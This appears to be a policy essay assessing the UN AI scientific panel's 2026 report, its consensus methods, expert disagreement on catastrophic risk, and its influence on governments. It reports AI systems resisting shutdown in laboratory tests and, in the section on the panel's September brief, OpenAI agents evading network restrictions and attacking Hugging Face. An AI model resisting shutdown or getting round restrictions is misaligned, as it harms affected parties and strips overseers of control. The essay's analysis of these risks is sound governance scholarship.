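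Abungu and colleagues write about power over rules, which a country can have without changing a scientific report. But their argument gives countries that build AI a selfish reason to care who writes such reports. If an Indian regulator may one day have to decide whether a dangerous model can be trained in Hyderabad, the United States and China both need that regulator to believe the evidence. The regulator could be more likely to believe it if an Indian scientist helped write the assessment and can explain in Delhi where its data came from.

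## Whether consensus hides the disagreements that matter

Maria Ressa told the General Assembly in June 2026 that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of writing the UN Panel's first report. According to the automatic transcript from UN Transcripts, she said there had been moments of "hair-tearing frustration", but scientists from every region had looked at the evidence and reached the same conclusions. Many people would expect national differences to matter more, with builder states worrying about catastrophe and user states worrying about present harms and missing out on development. A text acceptable to members from 37 countries would probably hide such a split between nations, but it may be hiding a different disagreement if people mainly divide along other lines.

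### What publics, newspapers and governments worry about

Opinion surveys do not show a clear divide between builders and users. In spring 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked more than 23,000 people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, and in the United States 39% did. These two builder states were near opposite ends of the list, and user states had results close to each, with 80% in Indonesia and 40% in Canada. Ipsos interviews people online, so in China and Indonesia it mostly reaches urban, well-educated people, which may explain part of the gap.

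The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries, not including China, in spring 2025. In the median country, 34% of people were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, but so were about half of Italians, Australians, Brazilians and Greeks, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. Roughly half of Americans had heard a lot about AI, compared with 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians. People in poorer countries may therefore be less worried partly because they know less about AI.

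Neither survey asked which harms people had in mind, but Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did, in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, and others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In both countries, even the United States, people worried more about the present harms than about catastrophe, whatever they had read. The headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms.

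News coverage shows a similar pattern. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyzed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that described a harm and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. An AI model selected the articles and sorted the harms into categories. Half the articles (50.6%) mentioned societal risks, chiefly lost jobs and political deception, and a third (32.9%) mentioned legal risks such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks, which include loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.2%.

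Societal risks ranked first in all six regions. Existential risks got the most attention in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and the least in Africa. North America, home to most frontier developers, was slightly below average at 6.7%. An outlet's politics could matter more than its location. In Oceania, 23.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks.

The low African figure fits the common view, but the North American one does not. The sample is also weak in the coverage that matters most here, with nothing from Latin America and nothing in Chinese, Arabic or Swahili. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls. When they checked the AI model against 1,060 harms that people had sorted by hand, it did so poorly on half the categories that they dropped them. Differences of two or three points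 between regions are therefore best ignored, though the large gap between societal and existential risks is probably real.

The common view fits governments worst. At the June briefing, Algeria's delegate mentioned experts' warnings about systems that are "becoming too powerful and too autonomous", and Russia's delegate asked what would keep AI under human oversight once models help to create their successors. Neither builder state raised these concerns. China talked about sharing technology, and the United States did not speak. American officials have complained elsewhere that the UN is too fearful.

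The evidence for the claim about missed development is stronger. Bangladesh asked what AI would do to jobs in garment factories and outsourcing firms. Costa Rica said Latin America and the Caribbean must not be reduced to markets, data sources or testing grounds for other regions' technology. But a government can fear both missing out on AI and losing control of it, and Algeria expressed both fears in the same three minutes.

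### What experts disagree about

Experts differ far more from one another than these publics do. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or at leading AI conferences. They asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%, which means a minority gave very high figures.

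The survey asked other researchers a narrower question, about the same outcome happening because humans could not control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that contains it, so the wording must have changed the answers. These figures show that many researchers take the risk seriously and disagree widely about it, but the figures are too sensitive to wording to measure the risk itself.

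The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, tested whether such disagreements shrink when people argue them through. For eight weeks in spring 2023 it brought together 11 AI specialists who were worried about the technology and 11 sceptics, most of them generalists with excellent records in forecasting contests. The two groups read each other's arguments, debated, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

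The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring them closer. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

The two groups agreed much more about the long run. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Severe harm included extinction or a collapse in population or well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things might go wrong and how badly.

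The institute published this exercise in March 2024. The participants had argued about models far weaker than today's, and 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, cannot represent the whole profession. In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due from a larger tournament it had run in 2022. The generalists had given AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI systems achieved that score in the summer of 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, the generalists more so. But the institute found no clear link between how accurate people had been and how much long-term risk they saw, so the results could not show which side was right about catastrophe.

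Bengio thinks people disagree mainly because they have different expectations of what AI will be able to do. At the report's launch, he said that when economists disagree about AI, it is typically because they have "a different mental picture of where AI will go", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. He added that some researchers think progress has plateaued, while others expect it to continue exponentially.

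The report by Bengio's own United Nations Panel contains evidence against this explanation. It describes a recent exercise in which economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and skilled forecasters estimated how much AI would add to American productivity growth. They gave one estimate of what they expected for 2030 (a median of 1.2% a year) and another assuming rapid AI progress (1.9–2.0%). If Bengio were right, their answers should have converged once they all assumed the same progress. But according to a footnote in the report, the vast majority of the disagreement remained, because the participants disagreed about how labour markets would absorb AI.

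Bengio's explanation may still hold for catastrophic risk, which depends more directly on what AI can do. On jobs, a labour minister would gain little by waiting for experts to agree about AI progress, because they would still disagree about what employers will do.

None of these disputes is mainly between countries, which makes Ressa's account believable but also limits what it shows. Forty scientists who have set national differences aside may still disagree widely about how likely a disaster is.

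### How three bodies settle their wording

The IPCC has the most elaborate procedure. Its authors write chapters and revise them after comments, first from other experts and then from governments too. They grade their main findings on two scales, confidence and likelihood. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Likelihood expresses probability in words, with "very likely" meaning at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "unlikely" at most 33%.

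Government delegates then meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. The authors can refuse a change that would contradict their chapters, but they find it harder to keep a true statement that a government wants removed. In 2014, for example, delegates took out figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the figures stayed in the longer report. Bengio mentioned "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary when he explained why the UN Panel keeps science and policy apart.

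The graded terms have served readers well. In 2001 the IPCC said greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the recent warming. It rated human influence "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, then called it unequivocal in 2021. A minister with no climate scientists on staff could see the case getting stronger. Bommasani wants AI researchers to copy much of this approach and values the terms because they let authors express doubt "without forcing artificial consensus".

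Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content of the International AI Safety Report, and government advisers could only ask for a note of dissent. The writers could therefore describe rival camps without either camp's permission. But readers depend on the chair, Bengio, to describe the camps fairly, and he is one of the best-known scientists to warn about losing control of AI.

When the UN Panel's members met in Madrid in April, they worked out what to do if one member disagreed with a conclusion so strongly that it held up the whole report. Bengio told the Assembly that they decided to give each member time to read the full text once it was written and then say "go" or "no-go". The report would state the disagreement of any member who refused at the end, but that member could not veto the majority's view, and in the end nobody refused.

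That is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. A member who thought the passage on loss of control was much too mild or too alarming would be unlikely to reject a 59-page report because of it. By Ressa's account, the members had written the report in about a month and a half, and a public objection would have embarrassed colleagues who were becoming friends. She said members could also record that they could not support a particular wording, and that such dissent "stays visible". The published report attributes no objection to anyone, so the dissent was apparently visible only to other members.

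In a disclaimer near the front of the United Nations report, members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", and none "is expected to endorse every single point". Readers can tell that some disagreement remained, but not on which points or among how many members. In June, the European Union and Britain had both asked how the Panel handled disagreements, and the EU had also asked how the report would reflect them.

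### What each procedure does to one disputed claim

Suppose the question is how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, with disastrous results, by 2050.

IPCC authors would probably split the claim that AI systems could resist shutdown and cause a disaster into two sentences. The first might say that AI systems have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests, with high confidence because several teams have seen it. The second would cover the disaster, where they would find little direct evidence and wide disagreement, so they would assign low confidence and perhaps not estimate a likelihood. When delegates reviewed the summary, a government with large AI companies might accept the first sentence but object to the word "disaster" in the second. If the authors could not persuade it, the second sentence might stay in a chapter but be cut from the summary, which is the only part most ministers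 read.

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report acknowledged that expert opinion on loss of control in the next several years varied greatly. Some experts found it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be severe. A minister reading this learns that experts disagree and roughly what the positions are, but not how many experts hold each one or what "modest" means.

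The UN Panel took a third course. It wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, that AI has violated safety instructions in laboratories to avoid being shut down, and that the risk of losing control of one or more agents "grows significantly" as systems get more freedom to act. It gave no probability or range and did not say who disagrees. Losing control of "one or more agents" could also mean anything from an agent deleting a company's files against orders to one that nobody on Earth can stop, so two members could both accept the sentence while thinking of quite different events.

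The Panel's examples of evidence gaps also omit loss of control, even though Bengio, a co-chair, answered Indonesia in June by naming the problem of getting AI agents to follow instructions. A minister who read only the report would not have learned that he ranks this problem so high among the open questions.

Time and evidence may explain part of this, since economists publish forecasts that a panel can quote, while hardly anyone can measure the chance of a disaster that has never happened. But the Panel printed economic estimates that run from a gain of less than 1% in productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation, with a sharp fall in wages. It could also have reported the spread of expert opinion on loss of control, with the same warnings.

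### The floor and the ceiling

Ressa told the Assembly that governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center". She repeated the point when the report launched on 1 July, calling it "the minimum we all agree on".

A consensus statement about risk can give a floor that every expert accepts, or a central estimate that some of them think is too high. Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. If all five have to agree that "the chance is at least this high", the figure can be no more than 0.1%, the least worried expert's estimate. If only three have to agree, the figure can rise to 5%, the median, which two of the experts will think is too high. Neither rule gives the average of the five estimates, which is about 15%.

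Ressa's phrase "minimum we all agree on" describes the first rule. Bengio's account is closer to the second. He said members sought consensus but sometimes included what "a sufficient majority" agreed on. The disclaimer fits his account better. Some members may therefore be less worried than the text suggests, so a government should not assume that the whole Panel would have gone further if it could.

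Ressa plainly would have gone further than the Panel did. She said at the launch that if the world stays on its present course, "humanity will fail to realize the gains it promises", as China Daily reported. The Panel wrote only that the gains are not automatic and depend on policy. Bengio's remarks about AI designing its own successors also went well beyond the report, which covers the subject very briefly. The United Nations published a personal message from the two co-chairs alongside the report, which at least keeps their views separate from the Panel's. But the other 38 members published no such message, so nobody outside the Panel can tell whether the co-chairs' views are typical.

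The caution that removes the most alarming claims from the report also removes the most hopeful ones, so if the report understates the dangers, it may understate the benefits too. A health minister who allows for dangers the report leaves out should also allow for benefits it leaves out.

A consensus estimate can leave out what experts have not agreed on, as happened in climate science. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because the published research did not support an agreed figure. The IPCC disclosed this, but a coastal planner who missed the caveat would have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case. *The Limits of Consensus*, published that year by Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues, argued that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement had hidden how uncertain the ice sheets were.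 The next assessment, in 2013, included an estimate for faster ice flow, and the top of the range rose to 82 centimetres for nearly the same period.

A government can reasonably infer from the UN Panel's text that the events it describes happened, because people from very different countries and professions looked at the laboratory results on deception and shutdown, and nobody objected strongly enough to refuse to sign. It can also infer that concern about loss of control is no longer a fringe position. But the text doesn't show how probable members think a disaster is, and a danger that the Panel hardly mentions isn't necessarily small. The members may have had no evidence about it, failed to agree or run out of time, and readers can't tell which.

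According to UN News, António Guterres said at the launch, "We can no longer say we did not know". That is fair for the laboratory results, but a minister who read every page would still not know whether most members put the chance of a catastrophe closer to 20% or to 0.12%.

### Whether to publish ranges and minority views

With a range, a government can see which of its decisions depend on the dispute. Even the sceptics' 0.12% in the 2023 exercise, about one chance in 800, is an expected loss of almost 10 million lives in a population of 8 billion. Cheap measures, such as making companies report serious incidents, would be easy to justify at either figure. Stopping the development of more capable AI for years, which might also delay medical research, is much easier to defend at 20%. A minister who knew this could require incident reports now and ask the experts for better evidence on whether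 to stop development. The phrase "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which the Panel uses in its summary, doesn't help a minister distinguish between the two kinds of decision.

Minority views can also turn out to be right, and readers who have seen them reported know what to watch for. The generalists who thought an Olympiad gold medal very unlikely had the stronger forecasting credentials, but a panel that reported only their view would have left governments unprepared for AI reaching gold-medal level in 2025.

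Defenders of consensus reply that divided reports are easier to ignore, while a text that all 40 members support is harder to attack. Tobacco companies benefited for decades from persuading people that scientists were undecided about smoking. A government that wanted to leave its AI companies alone could quote only the lowest figure in any range. Ressa said at the launch that careful, hedged warnings are quiet by nature and lose to louder voices.

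Research on how people react to uncertainty offers some support to both sides. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of a BBC news story, and found that giving a numerical range around a fact lowered trust only slightly, while vague verbal hedges lowered it more. But Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed the research the same year and found that people reacted worst to uncertainty in the form of open disagreement among experts. Most of these studies tested members of the public. Officials who read risk assessments for a living may react differently, and they have more use for the detail.

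Forty signed opinions would look like a quarrel and make it easy for governments to pressure their own nationals. The Panel could instead ask its members one precisely worded question, with a date and a definition of the disaster, and publish the median and spread of their anonymous answers. It would have to test the question first, because wording changed the answers so much in Grace's survey. It should also report separately the answers of members who study AI safety, since a specialist in crop forecasting may be no better at judging the risk than a minister.

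Members who write a dissent should be asked to cite their evidence and say what would change their minds. Some members work for technology companies or have ties to a state, and this rule would make it harder for them to use an unexplained objection to weaken a finding for reasons unrelated to evidence. None of this would need a new resolution, because the Panel describes its mandate as documenting disagreements as well as consensus, and its members have already agreed that a dissent can go at the end of a report.

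## Whether shared evidence arrives in time and changes what governments do

Even an assessment that describes experts' disagreements fairly can be useless, because it may reach a minister after the decision, or the minister may read it and do what the ministry had planned anyway.

### How long an assessment takes

Tony Oweke notes in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations that the IPCC's assessment cycles last six to seven years, and those of IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, last about three. The UN Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its report on 1 July, 120 days later. It will now report every year.

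The longer cycles allow much more review. The physical science volume of the IPCC's sixth assessment took 234 authors over three years, and they dealt with 78,007 comments from outside experts and governments. Outside reviewers see at least two drafts and usually have about eight weeks with each. IPBES also sends its drafts to outside experts and governments. Its 2019 global assessment took 145 authors three years and drew on about 15,000 sources.

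Two eight-week reviews would have taken 112 of the UN Panel's 120 days. Its members read one another's chapters instead, which catches only mistakes that one of the 40 can recognise. An outside labour economist might have pointed out that the American and Danish employment studies used different methods.

A slow report can still contain recent evidence. The IPCC stopped accepting new studies for its physical-science volume at the end of January 2021 and published it in August. The UN Panel's chart of AI test scores ran to the spring of 2026. The newest evidence in both was only months old, but those months matter far more for AI. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, which is the slowest rate the Panel cites, it will grow more than a thousandfold in six years, and an AI assessment on the IPCC's timetable would describe systems no longer in use.

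### How the July report had aged by December

The Panel called its report preliminary and wrote that any snapshot of the field "requires a commitment to revision". Some of its statements needed revision by early December.

In the United Nations report, the Panel gave the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, as 88%. That figure covers the three easier tiers. In September, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised fourth tier, which is the hardest. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared the tier saturated. Someone who relied on the Panel's figure would have thought the test still had room to measure progress, when it had almost none. But the Panel had also warned that AI was outgrowing a rising number of tests, and this remained accurate after the score was out of date.

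The Panel's evidence on AI research was old when the report came out. It cited benchmark results from late 2024, in which AI agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. The Panel said these results should be read as a floor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) has newer figures from the company's own work, though they are not directly comparable with the benchmark results. It estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided doubled from 23% in March, when the Panel first met, to 46% in October.

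The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's clearest example of AI defying its instructions came from laboratories, where systems had broken safety rules to avoid being shut down. A much stronger example, the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, was developing while the Panel wrote its July report. The agents had been getting around network restrictions since May, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Panel's page for its first thematic brief. The Panel could have included this in the July report only if OpenAI had noticed what was happening and told somebody, however fast the Panel wrote.

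Other parts of the report were still mostly current. In December, AI still served most of the world's languages poorly, and economists still knew little about its effects on informal work. A government can plan around findings like these for years. Test scores go out of date faster, so the Panel could print the date beside each result and note how fast the scores have been changing.

### What a brief gains in speed and loses in scrutiny

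The Panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident on 21 September, as heads of government were arriving in New York for the General Assembly. In an annual report, the same analysis would not have appeared until 2027.

The Panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and earlier research. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post corrected versions at the same address. The Panel therefore does some checking after publication that the IPCC would do before. Specialists will come back for the corrected version, but a president who read the brief in September probably won't read it again.

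In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI told journalists that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The Panel also explained in the release that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, and the brief gives no probability or date for one. An outside reviewer might have been useful here, because they could have asked whether the evidence from one incident supported the quoted claim, which newspapers are more likely to print than the caveat.

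Two weeks later, outside critics Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) questioned the Panel's choice of case and its explanation in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory group that proposed the Panel, so this was not an attack on the idea of having one. They think the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. In their account, the company gave the agents a fixed goal, closed off the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route. They argue that by writing about what the agents wanted, the Panel moved the blame from the company to its software.

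Tucker and colleagues also object to how the Panel read the agents' written reasoning. The Panel had explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind, but it then wrote that, to benefit the group, agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward. Tucker and colleagues reply that the written reasoning shows only which words were plausible given the model's training and the input.

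The Panel acknowledged the company's failures, and its press release called the neglect of basic cybersecurity "the default interpretation and immediate lesson". The two explanations are compatible, since a careless company can train agents that pursue the wrong goals, but they have different remedies. Research on how training shapes an agent's goals takes place mostly in builder states, while any country with courts can make companies pay for the damage they cause. The Panel discussed liability, noting that causation is hard to prove and that some losses would be too large for one company to cover. Its critics wanted liability at the centre of the brief, which would have been more practical for a user state.

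An IPCC-style review would probably have revealed this dispute before publication, but it would also have delayed the brief until well after the leaders had left. For an account of a recent incident, the Panel's decision to publish quickly seems right, provided that it publishes corrections and answers its critics in them.

### Experiments on information and decisions

In *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017), Valentina Bosetti and colleagues surveyed 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference, over half of whom were active negotiators. They asked how much the policymakers expected the world to warm by 2100, showed them a summary of climate models' forecasts, and asked again. The policymakers moved their estimates towards the forecasts but gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier opinions.

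Policymakers randomly assigned to see each model's estimate as well as a statistical range moved further toward the forecasts than those who saw only the range. A group of European business students began with similar beliefs but moved closer to the forecasts than the policymakers did, and responded the same way to every format. Testing only students would therefore have led to the wrong advice about how to present forecasts to negotiators.

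This supports publishing the spread of individual experts' estimates of AI risk. Diplomats who work on AI may also be easier to persuade than climate negotiators, who had spent years forming their views. But Bosetti and colleagues measured beliefs in an interview, and a government may not change its instructions when its negotiator changes her mind about the climate.

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues told mayors in Brazil about research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. This made municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. In a separate experiment, mayors were willing to pay for research results and changed their beliefs when they got them. On average, they trusted studies from poor countries no more than studies from rich ones.

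Reminder letters are cheap, and a mayor can send them without anyone else's agreement. Some decisions about AI are similar, such as telling hospitals to test a chatbot in the local language before they buy it. If the Brazilian result carries over, a clear finding from the Panel could change a fair number of these decisions. The mayors did not care where a study came from, and other officials may not either, so the Panel has reason to state clearly when a finding rests only on American data.

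Restraint in building dangerous AI is harder, because each state's effort achieves little unless others join in. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a similar problem in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), with 400 people in groups of ten. Each player had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each. Every chip put into a common pot paid all ten players €0.05. If the group put in fewer than 150 chips, a disaster occurred in the game and each player lost €15.

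When players know the threshold, they have a strong reason to reach it together. A player whose chip would be the 150th gives up at most €1 and saves €15. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the disaster, even when they knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

The result changed when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one in a hundred. The player who gives it gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the pot, a total of €0.20, which is more than a €0.10 chip is worth but less than a €1 chip. Selfish players therefore stop once the cheap chips are gone, at a total of 100, where disaster is practically certain. Yet each expensive chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so all of them would be better off if everyone gave everything. In the experiment, cooperation collapsed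 because players could agree on a target beforehand but did not give enough chips to meet it.

In a second paper, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range. With these payoffs, a €1 chip is worth giving only if €15 divided by the width of the range, plus €0.05, exceeds €1, which requires a range of less than about 16 chips. Players often avoided the disaster when the range was narrower than this, but almost never when it was wider.

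Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before people could no longer control it, or whether there is a single such point. If the game is a good guide, a scientific panel could halve that uncertainty without changing what governments do, because the range would still be too wide. Better evidence on how bad the disaster would be might not help either.

But the game's ten players were equals risking a few euros, whereas restraint in AI depends mostly on two governments and a handful of companies. Two governments can watch each other more closely than ten strangers can, and each can make its restraint depend on the other's.

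Evidence might also affect policy through the public. For *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues recruited 10,527 people online and told some of them that nearly all climate scientists agree humans are causing climate change. The message corrected many people's idea of how far scientists agree. The effect was 0.47 standard deviations, so the average person who read it gave a more accurate answer than about 68% of those who had not. The effects on people's own beliefs about climate change were only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and the message did not directly increase support for public action.

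A message about AI would start from a weaker position than the climate message did, because there is no comparable agreement to announce. Its readers might know less about the subject, which could help, since the climate message worked best on people who had not heard it before. But even a well-publicised AI assessment is unlikely to create much public pressure on a government by itself.

### Why the ozone assessments had an effect

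Supporters of shared assessment often cite the example of the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. For the next decade, national bodies published competing assessments. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that these had little effect on negotiations, but that an international assessment in the mid-1980s moved them forward. About 150 scientists from 11 countries contributed to it, which made it hard for any government to favor its own experts' account.

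Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs. Scientists had not yet established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica, so the treaty required a new assessment at least every four years to let governments tighten the limits as the evidence improved. They did so in 1990 and again in 1992, when they brought the end of CFC production in rich countries forward to 1996.

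Scientific evidence helped persuade countries to phase out CFCs, but commercial interests and trade rules also helped a great deal. In March 1988 a panel of scientists reported that ozone was declining over populated parts of the world. Within two weeks DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it would stop making them. The company was developing substitutes and could expect to sell them. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave importers a reason to join.

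The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out at first because they did not want to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 the treaty's members created a fund to cover poorer countries' costs. It started with $160 million for three years, with another $80 million to follow if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had known about the science for years, so it was probably the money that persuaded them.

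A few companies make most AI, as a few made most CFCs. But AI companies have no harmless substitute for frontier models that would let them keep their revenue, and user states cannot threaten to cut off trade with the countries that supply their AI. The proposed Global Fund on AI could play the role of the ozone fund, though it would pay for countries to use more AI, not less. The ozone treaty's timetable would be the easiest part for governments to copy. They could agree on something modest, such as reporting serious incidents, and set dates for reconsidering it using each new assessment.

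### What Geneva drew from the Panel's report

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the first Global Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July, had more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* gives higher figures of more than 4,200 participants from over 170 countries, and neither source explains the difference. Even by the lower country count, only about 30 UN members were absent, so at least about 88 of the 118 countries that had taken no part in the earlier AI initiatives must have attended.

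The Panel presented its findings to the meeting, and speakers used them. One speaker at a press appearance in Geneva quoted the Panel's point that closing the gaps will take sustained investment in countries' own capacity, according to the UN's automatic transcript. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says delegates discussed the findings under four headings, which Tanner and colleagues list as opportunities, the AI divide, safety, and human rights with human oversight. The organisers had by then been consulting governments and others for six months, and the report was five days old, so it probably had little influence on the choice of headings.

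The co-chairs of the Dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, later summed up where they saw governments converging. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access;
- gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries benefit;
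- human rights, and children's safety above all, matter at every stage of an AI system's life;
- no government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work together.

The Panel had made the first two points in July, and the phrase about capacity and access is similar to its own. But governments had ranked capacity-building first in the consultations, before they could have read the report, so the Panel may have given them better arguments for something they already wanted.

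Governments paid less attention to a warning they had not asked for. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. None of the four areas includes this warning. António Guterres did take it up, and the research organisation IISD lists his four priorities for the meeting as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The difference in attention fits what Bosetti and colleagues found in Paris, where policymakers gave new information less weight than their existing beliefs. It may also have a simpler cause, since co-chairs seeking agreement among 163 delegations will leave out whatever some of them dispute.

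The main practical proposal at the Geneva meeting was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which Chatham House describes as a way to link existing initiatives through a UN partnerships hub without creating a global regulator. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion in which some participants called the meeting the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI's direction, while others found it abstract.

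### What governments did afterwards

Yoshua Bengio briefed the Security Council on 23 September, two days after the Panel's brief came out. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Panel makes no recommendations, so these were presumably his own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for fast and accurate incident reporting.

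The five permanent members had all had the chance to read the same brief on the incident, but they disagreed about what to do. As 谭 reported for Xinhua, France wanted states to write rules together within the UN, Britain stressed that companies must be transparent, and China asked for development and safety to be given equal weight. Russia said each state should decide on its own controls, and the United States said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Two days was very little time for a shared account of the incident to lead to agreement on a response.

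Shared assessments have more clearly influenced legislation in the countries that build AI. Participants in the July discussion said that California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw on the International AI Safety Report as well as the state's own expert report. As with Chinese AI law, the reported influence was on how officials classify risks. This is probably the easiest kind of influence for an assessment to have, because lawmakers can borrow categories without accepting any estimate of how large the risks are.

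The participants gave no example from a user state. A user state could gain from using California's incident categories, because a company that already sorts its incidents that way could send the same report to Kenya at little extra cost. Only five months had passed since the UN Panel's report in July, and a law or national strategy usually takes longer than that. The first budgets that could reflect the report are those for 2027.

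Support for a panel can have little connection to domestic policy, as the European Union shows. In Geneva, the EU called for discussions to rest on "a credible, independent scientific baseline". That summer it also postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. It had proposed the delay in November 2025, before the Panel had any members, so the decision is weak evidence of how Europeans judged the July report. But the Panel's warning about safeguards did not lead them to reconsider the delay.

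The General Assembly has so far authorised no Global Dialogue after the one in May 2027, but the Panel's members serve until February 2029. Unless states extend the Dialogue, the Panel will have no meeting at which to present its 2028 report.
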